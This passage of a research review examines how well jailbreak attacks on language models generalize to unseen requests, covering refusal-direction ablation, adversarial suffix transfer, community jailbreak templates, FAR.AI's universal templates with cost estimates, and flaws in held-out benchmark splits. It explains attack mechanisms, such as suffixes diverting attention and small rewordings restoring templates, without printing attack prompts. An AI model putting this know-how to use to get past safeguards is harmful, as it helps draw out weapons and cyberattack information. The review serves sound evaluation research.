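Two experiments on 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, show that the direction has a causal role in refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed the component along it from the activations throughout each model, the models gave unsafe answers to many of 100 harmful requests that they would normally refuse. When they added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that it could be dangerous.

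A direction computed from one set of harmful requests controlled refusal on another set, with any overlap between the two removed, so the experiment tested unseen behaviors. This is good evidence that a model represents refusal in much the same way for many requests, which a universal attack would need.

With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench's 159 plain test requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text), but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt. Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78% or 79% with or without a system prompt. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of Llama's prompt fully explains the gap between its two figures. Whatever the cause, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction alone controls refusal.

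"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also uses the refusal direction to study jailbreak suffixes, though on a much smaller scale, with one suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The experiment ran 128 harmful instructions that the model refused in three forms: alone, with the jailbreak suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the instruction was alone or had a random suffix. The jailbreak suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests.

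In one experiment, the eight attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. With the jailbreak suffix in place, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed less to the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured the same hijacking over many suffixes. In both accounts, the suffix draws attention away from the request, so the signal that would trigger a refusal never builds up at the point where the reply begins.

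### A million pairs of suffix and request

A single suffix can't show whether suffixes that push a model further from refusal also work on more requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times on each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, producing 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried every suffix on every request except the one it was trained on. All 990,000 pairs per model are therefore held out in the sense used here. An independent assistant checked 2,000 of the judge's labels and agreed with 98.65%.

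Some suffixes worked on many requests, and some requests could be jailbroken with many different suffixes. A suffix sometimes failed on the request it was optimized on but worked on others.

An obvious guess is that a suffix carries over to requests similar to its own. Ball and colleagues measured the similarity between requests and found that it had only a weak effect. A better predictor was what they call the suffix push. Let s be the strength of the refusal signal, meaning the component of the activations along the refusal direction. Then for a request r and a suffix p:

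push(r, p) = s(r) − s(r + p)

The push is how far the suffix lowers a request's refusal signal. The table below shows the factor by which the odds of success increase when each measure rises by one standard deviation, and the share of the variation in success that the measures explain. The last column combines the push with the request's refusal signal before any suffix is added and with how far the suffix moves the activations in other directions.

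| Model | Odds multiplier, similarity | Odds multiplier, push | Variation explained by similarity | Variation explained by the three activation measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.9 | 13 | 4.8% | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.1 | 18 | 0.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.9 | 35 | 3.5% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.8% | 19% |

On Llama 2, a pair with a 1% chance of success would have a 26% chance if the push were one standard deviation stronger.

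The weak effect of similarity favors attackers over defenders, since a suffix's success doesn't seem to be confined to requests close in subject to the one it was trained on. But JailbreakBench has only 100 short requests, and the similarity measures rely on two ways of turning text into numbers, so a kind of similarity that neither captures could still matter.

Although the push has a strong effect, Ball and colleagues measure it on the same suffix and request whose outcome they predict, just before the model starts to reply. The measurement reflects something real about the process, but researchers can't use it to predict whether a suffix will work on a new request until the model has processed the two together. The results are also correlations, and a suffix that makes the model comply for another reason might lower the refusal signal too.

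The effect of the request varied by model. When all three measures were in the analysis, requests with a strong refusal signal were harder to jailbreak on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2, with the largest effect on Vicuna. Part of the Vicuna result may come from requests that it answers without a suffix. The 990,000 pairs include all 100 requests, so these answers count as successes for every suffix.

To get closer to a causal test, Ball and colleagues had a model reword each request in ten ways. Versions with a weaker refusal signal were only slightly easier to jailbreak. The correlations were −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so the refusal signal explained between 1% and 3% of the differences between rewordings.

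Breadth on Llama 3.2 was very low throughout. One run used ordinary GCG to make suffixes on 20 requests that the model refuses, then tried each suffix on all 20. Only 552 of 40,000 pairs succeeded, or 1.4%. Even that score could be several times too high, because it includes each suffix's training request, which makes up one in 20 of the tests. Ben-Tov and colleagues also include the training request, but it is only one in 741 of their tests and adds a tenth of a percentage point to their score.

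### Attacks that seem to work differently

Both accounts above describe suffixes. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, asked whether other jailbreaks work the same way. They applied 35 attack methods, including role play, encodings, requests for a particular output format and GCG suffixes, to 300 harmful requests. With the unmodified requests, this made 10,800 prompts, which they ran on five open models. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict from the activations at the prompt's last token whether the attack would succeed.

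They tested the probes in two ways. First, they trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the other 20%, with every attack method in both parts. Second, they left one attack method out of training and tested on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. The ranges below cover three types of probe. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Accuracy on known attack methods | Mean accuracy on a held-out attack method |
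|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

The probes did well on attack methods they had trained on but little better than guessing on new ones, except on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues say has had no explicit safety training. They conclude that different methods exploit different features of the activations, and that no single direction explains all jailbreaks. If success always depended on a weak refusal signal at the last token, a probe could have learned that signal from any nine methods and recognized it in the tenth.

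The drop has at least two other possible explanations. First, success rates vary widely between attack methods, from a median of 26% on Ministral to over 90% for the best method. A probe can therefore score well on known methods by recognizing the method and learning how often it works, which doesn't help with a new one. Second, the probes had to predict success, while the refusal direction is meant to explain refusals, and some attacks fail without a refusal. If a model can't decode an encoded request, it may reply with nonsense, which the judge counts as a failure even though the refusal signal was weak.

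Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features that their probes can't detect. They also have some causal evidence for the features they did find. When they used one type of probe to shift the models' activations away from the pattern linked to jailbreak success, compliance with 100 plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%.

By contrast, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a vector extracted from a single class of jailbreaks can weaken jailbreaks from other classes that look quite different, which suggests a common mechanism. The results can both be true if several kinds of attack share a component that an intervention can reduce, while each also depends on features of its own that a probe uses to predict success.

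Later studies complicate the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the question is unclear. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, cites work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a harmfulness signal, found at the request, from a refusal signal, found at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal intact. We would expect this if the suffix stops information in the request from reaching the last template tokens.

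### What the accounts predict for new requests

If suffixes succeed mainly by drawing attention away from the request, how widely a suffix works depends largely on the suffix itself. A suffix with a high dominance score on a handful of requests should work on many others, and the subject of the training request should matter little. This is consistent with the weak effect of similarity that Ball and colleagues found. Suffixes may work less well on long, detailed requests than on the single-sentence requests in AdvBench and similar sets, because a long request gives the last template tokens more to attend to. If so, a held-out test on short requests would overstate how well a suffix works on long ones. None of these studies tests this.

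The request matters more in the refusal-direction account. A suffix that lowers the refusal signal by a similar amount on every request would succeed where the signal starts weak and fail where it starts strong. The same suffix could then score very differently on two held-out sets only because one contains more requests that the model refuses firmly. Researchers with access to a model's activations could check for this by measuring the signal on both the training and the held-out behaviors before running the attack. If refusal has several related directions, as the 2026 work suggests, a suffix might also work less well on categories of harm far from its training request, though the safety categories are close enough that this is a matter of degree.

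Kirch and colleagues' findings bear on extrapolating from one kind of attack to another. They don't predict that a particular attack will fail on new requests, because all 300 requests appeared with every method and only the attack was new in their second test. If a suffix and a role-play prompt exploit different features, they may fail on different requests, and a good score for the suffix on 100 new behaviors would not predict how well the role-play prompt would do on the same 100.

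## How is breadth tested for prompt templates that people write?

A prompt template has training behaviors, just as a suffix found by search does. They are the requests its writer tried while drafting it, putting each one in the slot, reading the reply and changing the wording. Researchers who run a suffix search know which behaviors they used and can publish the list, but people who write templates rarely keep one. If every request was about shoplifting, the finished template may work only on petty crime, and nobody could tell that from its text.

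### Requests that nobody wrote down

A template may also have more than one author. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts for *Do Anything Now*, all shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 accounts that posted them shared only one, but 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. Visitors to one of the websites, JailbreakChat, voted on how well each template worked on ChatGPT. People presumably based their revisions and votes on requests they had tried, so a popular template has training and validation behaviors, but their number and subjects are unknown.

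Templates copied from the internet come without records of these requests, but researchers could collect them by having people write templates in a study. For example, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a user study of how 92 people create jailbreak prompts.

Without the training behaviors, the researcher can't compute a training ASR or a generalization gap, and has only the held-out ASR. The researcher also has to choose the held-out requests afterward, using ones that the template's author can't have tried, such as newly written or private requests. Even then, the new requests may resemble the ones the author used, which would make the score closer to a training score than it looks.

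If a company has used a published list of requests in safety training, its model may refuse those requests in any template and still answer similar ones that aren't on the list. The template would then look narrower than it is. The security company Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data.

### Two designs from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (*Jailbroken*, 2023) planned in advance to use two separate sets of requests. They wrote attacks for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 and tested them on 32 requests. They took 16 of these from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records people's attempts to get harmful answers from a model. They then had GPT-4 generate a larger set and removed every request that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without an attack, which left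 317.

They held out the 317 requests, and didn't use them to design attacks or look at them until they had finished collecting data. Because queries and labeling are expensive, they tested each attack on the 32 requests first and ran only the best ones on the larger set. The 32 therefore served as validation behaviors, and probably as training behaviors too. Because of the filter, GPT-4 and Claude complied with almost none of the held-out requests without an attack, so nearly any success there was due to the attack.

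The new attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 from the companies' own red-teaming. These figures appear to describe the attacks as a group, like Zou and colleagues' any-suffix score, so they don't show how broadly any one template works. Wei and colleagues also counted any on-topic reply as a success, without scoring its quality.

The difference between 100% and 96% doesn't cleanly measure generalization either, because the experiment can't separate two opposing effects. The attackers knew the 32 requests, which should have made those easier to jailbreak, but the companies had used such examples to inform safety training, which should have made them harder.

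Shen and colleagues started with templates that other people had written, so they had to make the split afterward. They built a set of questions covering 13 scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, such as hate speech and malware, and tested templates on six models. They report the size of the set as 107,250 "samples", which is probably the number of combinations of template, question and repeat, since that would be a huge number of distinct questions. If so, they can't have run all 1,405 templates on the same questions, because 107,250 isn't a multiple of 1,405.

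The five most effective templates reached an ASR of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across the six models, ASR was highest for political lobbying (85.5%), legal opinions (79.4%) and pornography (76.1%). This ranking doesn't show which subjects the templates affected most, because ASR also counts answers the models would have given without a template. One of the six models, Dolly, gave harmful answers 85.7% of the time with no template, and a model might reasonably answer many questions about lobbying or the law.

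Shen and colleagues also found that templates can lose their breadth when a model is updated. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the templates had an ASR below 10% on the same requests. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective templates restored much of their success, raising their ASR from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update seems to have made ChatGPT, or a filter around it, better at recognizing particular texts. A template's held-out ASR therefore applies only to one exact wording and one version of the model.

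### Three popular templates on 160 questions

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models using 160 questions, ten in each of 16 categories drawn from five companies' usage policies. The researchers took some questions from earlier sets, including AdvBench, generated others with a model, and removed duplicates. By their count, AdvBench had 24 questions about bombs. Two people checked that each question broke the policy for its category.

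Three of the attacks were the templates with the most votes on JailbreakChat. The site stopped updating in May 2023, before Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, so the people who wrote these templates can't have worked from the published requests.

| Model | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 99% | 91% | 89% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 93% | 79% | 65% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13% | 14% | 20% |
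| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 8% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 56% | 52% |
| PaLM 2 | 88% | 61% | 54% |
| Average | 62% | 43% | 43% |

Template A worked for nearly every question on some models and for none on others, so its breadth can only be stated for a particular model. Visitors to the site had voted on how well the templates worked on ChatGPT, which may help explain the 99% on GPT-3.5. The 100% on DeepSeek-V3 is harder to explain by those votes, since that model came out more than a year after the site stopped updating.

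Llama 3 gave fewer harmful answers with templates A and C than with no template. The judge counted 39% of its answers to the plain questions as harmful, but none of its answers with either template. Chu and colleagues suggest that strongly trained models recognize such well-known templates and refuse whatever request comes with them. A table of success rates doesn't show this drop unless it includes the baseline. Setting negative differences to zero, as Meade and colleagues did for ΔASR, would also hide it.

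A baseline of 39% also makes it unclear whether the model should have refused all 160 requests. The set matches the description of the 160 policy-based prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. If it is the same set, a high score in the political category, where they found only one clear violation, is weak evidence that a jailbreak worked. Chu and colleagues labeled each category as either a violation of general moral principles or one that may depend on the region, which helps interpret differences between categories. Each category has only ten questions, so a single answer changes its score by ten percentage points.

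Chu and colleagues ran each attack separately on every question, but their scores for fixed templates and GCG measure different things. A fixed template's text stays the same, so this is a held-out test. GCG searched for a new suffix for each question, so its 57% average on five open models is a score on training behaviors. It measures how often a search succeeds when the attacker can run a new one for each request. Template A averaged 41% on the same models, which is how often one copied text worked.

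### FAR.AI's 360 requests

The fullest recent test of templates is the FAR.AI study from the first section. Timm and colleagues wrote new requests for it instead of reusing a published set. They wrote 72 for each of five fields, four about weapons and one about cyberattacks.

Half of the requests in each field belong to a set called DeepHarm, whose requests ask for specific technical information and state no motive. Each field has 36 DeepHarm requests, six for each of six subfields. Outside experts checked that these requests made technical sense and had little legitimate use. The other half, called Propensity, are more general requests with an obviously harmful purpose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its safeguards broken, drafted most of the requests in both sets.

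The experts agreed less about the chemical and explosives requests, which overlap more with ordinary industrial and teaching material. Timm and colleagues therefore also asked each of the four models to classify all 360 requests as harmful or safe. Counting refusals to classify as "harmful", 1,439 of the 1,440 classifications were "harmful". They also sent every request to every model ten times without a jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten attempts succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered only 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none, so the problem with the 39% baseline in the older comparison hardly arises here.

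### 1,500 templates

The templates came from 67 building blocks that Timm and colleagues adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. Twenty-three of them frame the request, and every template uses one of these. The others add to the framing, encode the text, or send a fixed follow-up message after the model's first answer. The blocks combine into more than 100 million possible templates.

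Timm and colleagues made two pools of combinations. For the random pool, they chose 1,000 without regard to which blocks work well. For the expert pool, one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together 500 based on what tends to work in practice. Both pools cover the 23 framings about evenly.

The pools differ in how much is known about their training behaviors. Nobody adjusted the random combinations after seeing results, but Timm and colleagues had already tested the blocks on requests they don't describe. The expert pool also reflects one person's memory of what worked on earlier requests, and that person didn't record which ones. Some of those requests may have been similar to the test set. The Propensity requests for chemistry, biology and cyber started from a 2025 dataset whose creators include FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave.

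### Three stages, and a reused set of requests

Running 1,500 templates on 360 requests and four models would take 2.16 million prompts. To save money, Timm and colleagues tested the templates in stages and decided separately for each template, model and field whether to continue.

| Stage | Requests per field | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24, none of them from stage 1 | 12 |
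| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

Each stage had equal numbers of DeepHarm and Propensity requests. Stage 1 took 240,000 prompts, and the later stages ran only on the combinations that survived. (Timm and colleagues set the bar at "at least 75%" in describing stage 3 and "greater than 75%" elsewhere, so a template that succeeds on exactly 54 of 72 is a borderline case.)

The early stages are lenient, so they reject few good templates. If the requests behave like independent draws, a template with a true breadth of 75% in a field passes both stages about 97% of the time, while one with a breadth of 30% passes less than 1% of the time.

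Stage 3, however, appears to include the 32 requests already used to choose which templates reached it. Timm and colleagues say that the stage 2 requests are different from those in stage 1, but they make no such claim for stage 3, and each field has only 72 requests in total. By the definitions used here, the 32 reused requests are validation behaviors, and only 40 of the 72 are still held out.

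Reusing the early requests could in principle affect which templates count as universal. If each request gives the same result both times, a template that succeeded on all 32 early requests would need to succeed on only 22 of the 40 new ones (55%) to count as universal. A template that barely passed the early stages, with 16 of 32, would need 38 of the 40.

The early stages inflate a template's score only slightly because they are so lenient. A template with a true breadth of 65% would gain less than one percentage point, on average, from having to pass them. The final cutoff inflates scores more. A template with a true breadth of 70% has about a one in five chance of reaching 54 of 72 by luck, and with hundreds of candidates, some will. The score that earns a template the label "universal" is therefore slightly too high, and an unbiased estimate of its breadth would need requests that weren't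 used to select it.

Under the 75% rule, a universal template can fail on up to 18 requests in a field, so it must succeed on at least 18 of the 36 DeepHarm requests even if it succeeds on every Propensity one. A template that gets answers only to vague, openly malicious questions therefore can't pass. But the 18 failures could all be in three of the six DeepHarm subfields, so a template counted as universal for biology might fail on every technical question about, for instance, viruses, bacteria and toxins.

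### Results by model

| Model | Universal templates, random pool of 1,000 | Universal templates, expert pool of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

This table counts a template once if it passed in at least one field. Timm and colleagues describe the expert counts as roughly ten times the random counts, but the expert pool is half the size. The expert's templates were 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

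In a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI adds the pools together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini. No two combine exactly the same parts, but many have most of their parts in common. Timm and colleagues correct for this overlap in their estimate of what an attacker would have to spend, but not in the counts.

The successes also span many framings. The expert pool has about 22 templates per framing, so the 385 successes on Grok 4.5 must come from at least 18 of the 23 framings, and the 231 on Gemini from at least 11.

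Counting universal templates also shows whether some attacks work on every request, which an average success rate doesn't. Gray Swan's tracker reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, which is 5.7% for chemical weapons requests on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Every attack might work on about one request in 18, or one attack in 18 might work on every request. The second case is much worse for the developer, because anyone who finds that attack can reuse it. Telling the two cases apart requires scoring each attack separately over many requests, as Timm and colleagues did.

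### How many fields one template covers

Universal templates from the expert pool were much more likely than those from the random pool to work in three or more fields. The expert therefore added breadth across fields as well as within them.

No template covered all five fields on Grok 4.5, because neither pool produced a universal template for biology on that model. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every field tested. In the study, however, $58 is the average cost of finding a template that is universal in at least one field.

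The table below shows, for the two weaker models, how often the company's service blocked plain requests before the model saw them, and how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal template. The cost is for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and tests each template on a few requests before spending more on it.

| Field | Grok 4.5, plain requests blocked | Grok 4.5, estimated cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated cost |
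|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | None found | 99% | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Biology is the most heavily blocked field on both models and the only one without a universal template. A template that works well in chemistry may fail in biology just because the company put a stronger filter there. Testing on any number of held-out chemistry requests can't reveal this.

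Blocking is only part of the explanation, though. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request in all five fields, but GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked only about 1% of the chemical requests and 8% of those about explosives, and it had no universal templates in those fields either. The judge's many misses in biology may also partly explain the zero there. Universal templates for biology are possible, since the expert pool had produced ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3.

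The random templates nearly always did well in the same fields as the expert templates. Across the ten combinations of field and weaker model, the rank correlation between the two pools' average success rates was 0.93. Timm and colleagues take this to mean that expertise strengthens attacks on weak points that random search has already exposed. The correlation also suggests that how well templates work in a field depends more on the model and its filters than on the style of template.

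The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed grading breadth instead of setting one cutoff. The group's draft rating for cyberattacks gives a jailbreak a scope score from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A jailbreak scores zero if it works for one specific action or target and can't be adapted, and three if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. A template that Timm and colleagues call universal for cyber would probably score three, because it must have at least 18 DeepHarm successes across at least three of the six subfields, which include malware, network intrusion and denial of service.

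### What fixed templates leave out

Every attack in the FAR.AI study was fixed in advance, including the text of any follow-up messages. Because of the cost, Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the target model, including GCG and automatic searches that need only the model's replies. They say such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. They also didn't tune the expert pool to any one model or field, so a person who concentrated on one could probably do better.

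These choices matter more when a test finds no universal templates than when it finds many. Finding 385 for Grok 4.5 shows that they exist, but finding none for Claude Fable 5 in 1,000 random draws shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so about 300,000 could still be universal, not counting new framings or old ones adapted to the model.

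## Are the held-out behaviors really different from the training ones?

A behavior counts as held out if it did not influence the attack, even if a rewording of it did. Suppose a behavior set contains nine wordings of the same request. A random split will probably put some of them in training and others in the test set. An attack that works only on that request will then succeed on held-out behaviors.

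### How often AdvBench repeats itself

The problem matters most for AdvBench, because Zou and colleagues and many later researchers drew both their training and their held-out behaviors from it. The HarmBench team counted 58 distinct behaviors among AdvBench's roughly 500 requests, and Chu and colleagues counted 24 questions about bombs. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024), which describes an attack that trains a language model to write suffixes, reports more than 24 requests about making bombs and another 62 about fraud or theft. The HarmBench team's 58 behaviors are groups of requests that amount to the same request, whereas the 62 requests about fraud or theft share only a subject and can ask for quite different help.

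Basani and Zhang argue that, because of this repetition, even a strict split, in which no request appears on both sides, can't fully guarantee that the two sides differ in meaning or wording.

We can roughly estimate the overlap by assuming that each of the 58 distinct behaviors comes in about nine versions. If a researcher draws 25 training requests at random, about a third of the remaining requests will have another version in the training set. With 50 training requests, more than half will, and with 80% of the set, practically all will.

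Let w be the share of held-out behaviors that reword a training behavior, and assume that the attack does as well on the rewordings as on the originals. Then:

held-out ASR = w × training ASR + (1 − w) × ASR on new behaviors

Subtracting this from the training ASR gives:

measured gap = (1 − w) × true gap

The suffix from the first section scored 96% in training and 40% on 100 other requests, a gap of 56 points. If a third of those 100 were rewordings of training requests, and the suffix worked on them as often as it did in training, it would work on only 12% of the new behaviors, and the true gap would be 84 points. With an 80/20 split of AdvBench, the measured gap would be close to zero even for a narrow attack.

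The correction is small for the best-known result. Zou and colleagues' shared suffix scored 88% on its 25 training behaviors and 84% on 100 others with Llama-2-7B-Chat. If w is a third, the true gap is six points instead of four, and the suffix would still work on about 82% of new behaviors. Ball and colleagues found that the similarity between two requests has little effect on whether a suffix carries over, which also suggests that rewordings inflate suffix scores less than one might expect. This evidence applies less to methods that train on most of a dataset, such as suffix-writing models, because they have many more chances to learn the dataset's patterns.

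### What each kind of split keeps apart

| Design | What is new about the test behaviors | What a high score is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one set | In the worst case, only the wording | The attack doesn't depend on the literal text of its training behaviors |
| Split by clusters of similar requests | The specific thing requested | The attack works on other requests about the same subjects |
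| Whole category left out | The subject | The attack doesn't depend on the subjects it was built on |
| Different dataset | The people who wrote the requests, their phrasing and their mix of subjects | The attack doesn't depend on one list's habits |
| Different form or technical depth | The length, format or level of detail | The attack works on requests unlike the usual one-sentence benchmark item |

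The designs run roughly from weakest to strongest, but this order may not always hold. A second dataset may repeat many of the first one's requests, and a left-out category may be similar to one used in training.

### Keeping reworded requests together

Splitting by clusters means grouping requests that ask for the same thing and putting each group entirely in training or entirely in the test set. HarmBench bans tuning on rewordings of a test behavior for a similar reason.

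People can group the requests by reading them. For a long list, a researcher can use an embedding model, which turns each request into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then group requests whose numbers are closer than some cutoff. If the cutoff is too strict, paraphrases stay in separate groups and the leak remains. If it is too loose, requests for tutorials on two different crimes may land in the same group because both ask for a tutorial.

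If the test set contains no rewordings of the training requests, a high score shows that the attack works on more than rewordings. The two sets can still cover the same subjects, for example with one kind of fraud in training and another in the test.

Another check keeps the random split and needs no extra queries to the model. The researcher measures the distance from each held-out behavior to the nearest training behavior, then reports the ASR separately for near and far ones. If the attack does as well on the far ones, rewordings of training behaviors can't be responsible for its score. With either check, requests from the same cluster tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 requests in 20 clusters provide less information than 100 unrelated ones.

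### Leaving out a whole category

The next step is to build the attack without any requests about, say, weapons, and then test it on weapons requests. Meade and colleagues did a version of this when they tested suffixes on a hate speech benchmark, since none of the training behaviors covered hate speech.

A raw score on the left-out category is hard to interpret because some categories are harder than others. If an attack built without weapons requests succeeds on 30% of them, the cause could be poor generalization or just firm refusals in that category. A second attack, built with weapons requests in the training set, separates the two:

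category gap = ASR on category c when c is in training − ASR on c when c is left out

If the second attack also succeeds on only about 30% of weapons requests, without having trained on any, then leaving the category out didn't lower its success rate. Each side of the comparison needs several searches, because a gap between two single searches could be luck. The 1,200 suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues made varied widely in how broadly they worked.

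The broadest evidence about single categories comes from *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026), a study that changed the models instead of the prompts. Kabir and Tiganj retrained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to comply with harmful requests. In one of their methods, reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each harmful request, a judge model gave higher scores to answers that broke a safety policy more seriously, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

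One experiment retrained copies of the models on requests from a single category each and tested every copy on the other categories as well. The requests came from AIR-Bench, which sorts harmful requests by type. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of the answers averaged about 4.6 across all categories, and the copies scored only slightly higher on the category they had trained on. The main exception was the copy trained on privacy requests. Its result isn't evidence that training on other categories fails to carry over to privacy requests. One possible reason for the exception is that the original models already answered many privacy requests, leaving little refusal for the training to remove, but this is a guess.

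Kabir and Tiganj also found that the activations of copies trained on different categories resembled one another more than they resembled the original model's. In their main comparison, training on 64 AIR-Bench requests from mixed categories brought both models near the top of the harmfulness scale on two other datasets, AdvBench and HEx-Phi.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Retraining changes the model's weights, which affects how it responds to every request. A suffix leaves the weights unchanged and has to overcome the model's refusal each time. It may fail on the categories that the model refuses most firmly, whereas training can continue until those refusals disappear too. The experiment also didn't involve company filters, such as those that blocked most plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It does suggest that refusals in different categories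 depend on shared parts of the model, as the research on refusal directions also found. This makes it more plausible that a suffix will work on a left-out category, but that still has to be tested directly.

### A hundred prompts written to be different

Basani and Zhang doubted that AdvBench could be split cleanly into training and test sets, so they made a new test set of 100 prompts. They started from 127 AdvBench requests that models such as Llama 2 7B were especially good at refusing. They gave these to a model without safety training and told it to write new prompts of similar difficulty that were independent of the originals, deliberately varying the syntax and phrasing.

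They acknowledge that a change in syntax doesn't guarantee a new meaning, so they also compared how often each token appeared in the old and new prompts. They used two standard measures, both of which are zero when the frequency distributions are identical. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average penalty for using one distribution to predict the other, and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric variant that can't exceed 1. They report a KL divergence of 0.155 and a JS divergence of 0.368, which they call moderate, and conclude that the overlap in harmful content is limited.

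A difference in token frequencies doesn't show that two sets ask for different behaviors, because token frequencies describe wording. "Make a bomb" and "construct an explosive device" have almost no words in common but ask for the same thing, so a set made by paraphrasing every AdvBench request could score as very different from AdvBench. The figures also need a baseline, since two random samples from the same list would differ somewhat in their token counts, especially if one contained only 100 short prompts.

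The two numbers are also inconsistent, because a KL divergence of 0.155 limits the JS divergence to at most about 0.28 for any pair of distributions. The 0.368 may be the square root of the JS divergence, which some software returns, and the divergence itself would then be about 0.135. Or the KL calculation may have skipped tokens that appear in only one of the sets.

The scores on the new prompts are more informative. The table below shows results on Llama 2 7B with one attempt per request. The judge, GASPEval, is a language model that checks each answer against 21 questions.

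| Attack | Where the suffix for a test request comes from | AdvBench | The 100 new prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | A separate search on that request | 46% | 5% | 31% |
| AutoDAN | A separate search on that request | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| AdvPrompter | A model trained to write suffixes | 21% | 1% | 19% |
| GASP | A model trained to write suffixes | 24% | 9% | 15% |

Basani and Zhang note that every attack does worse on the new prompts than in the papers that introduced it, and they attribute this to the prompts' distance from the training data. That can't explain the results for GCG and AutoDAN in the first two rows, because both search directly on each test request and have no training data to generalize from. Their scores fell from 46% to 5% and from 35% to 0% because the new prompts, which were modeled on the hardest requests in AdvBench, are harder. A low score for GASP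 or AdvPrompter on these prompts therefore reflects the prompts' difficulty as well as their novelty.

GCG and AutoDAN can also serve as controls for the move to HarmBench, where GCG kept 67% of its AdvBench score and AutoDAN kept 63%. GASP also kept 63%, so its drop is about what harder requests alone would produce. AdvPrompter kept 90%. GASP's AdvBench figure is evidently a training score, because its suffix-writing model learned from all 519 requests in the version of AdvBench that Basani and Zhang used. The model also trained on feedback from GASPEval, which may have raised GASP's scores in all three columns.

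How difficult a prompt set is also depends on the model being attacked. On Mistral 7B, GASP did better on the 100 new prompts (64%) than on AdvBench (56%) or HarmBench (55%).

### One suffix on AdvBench and on HarmBench

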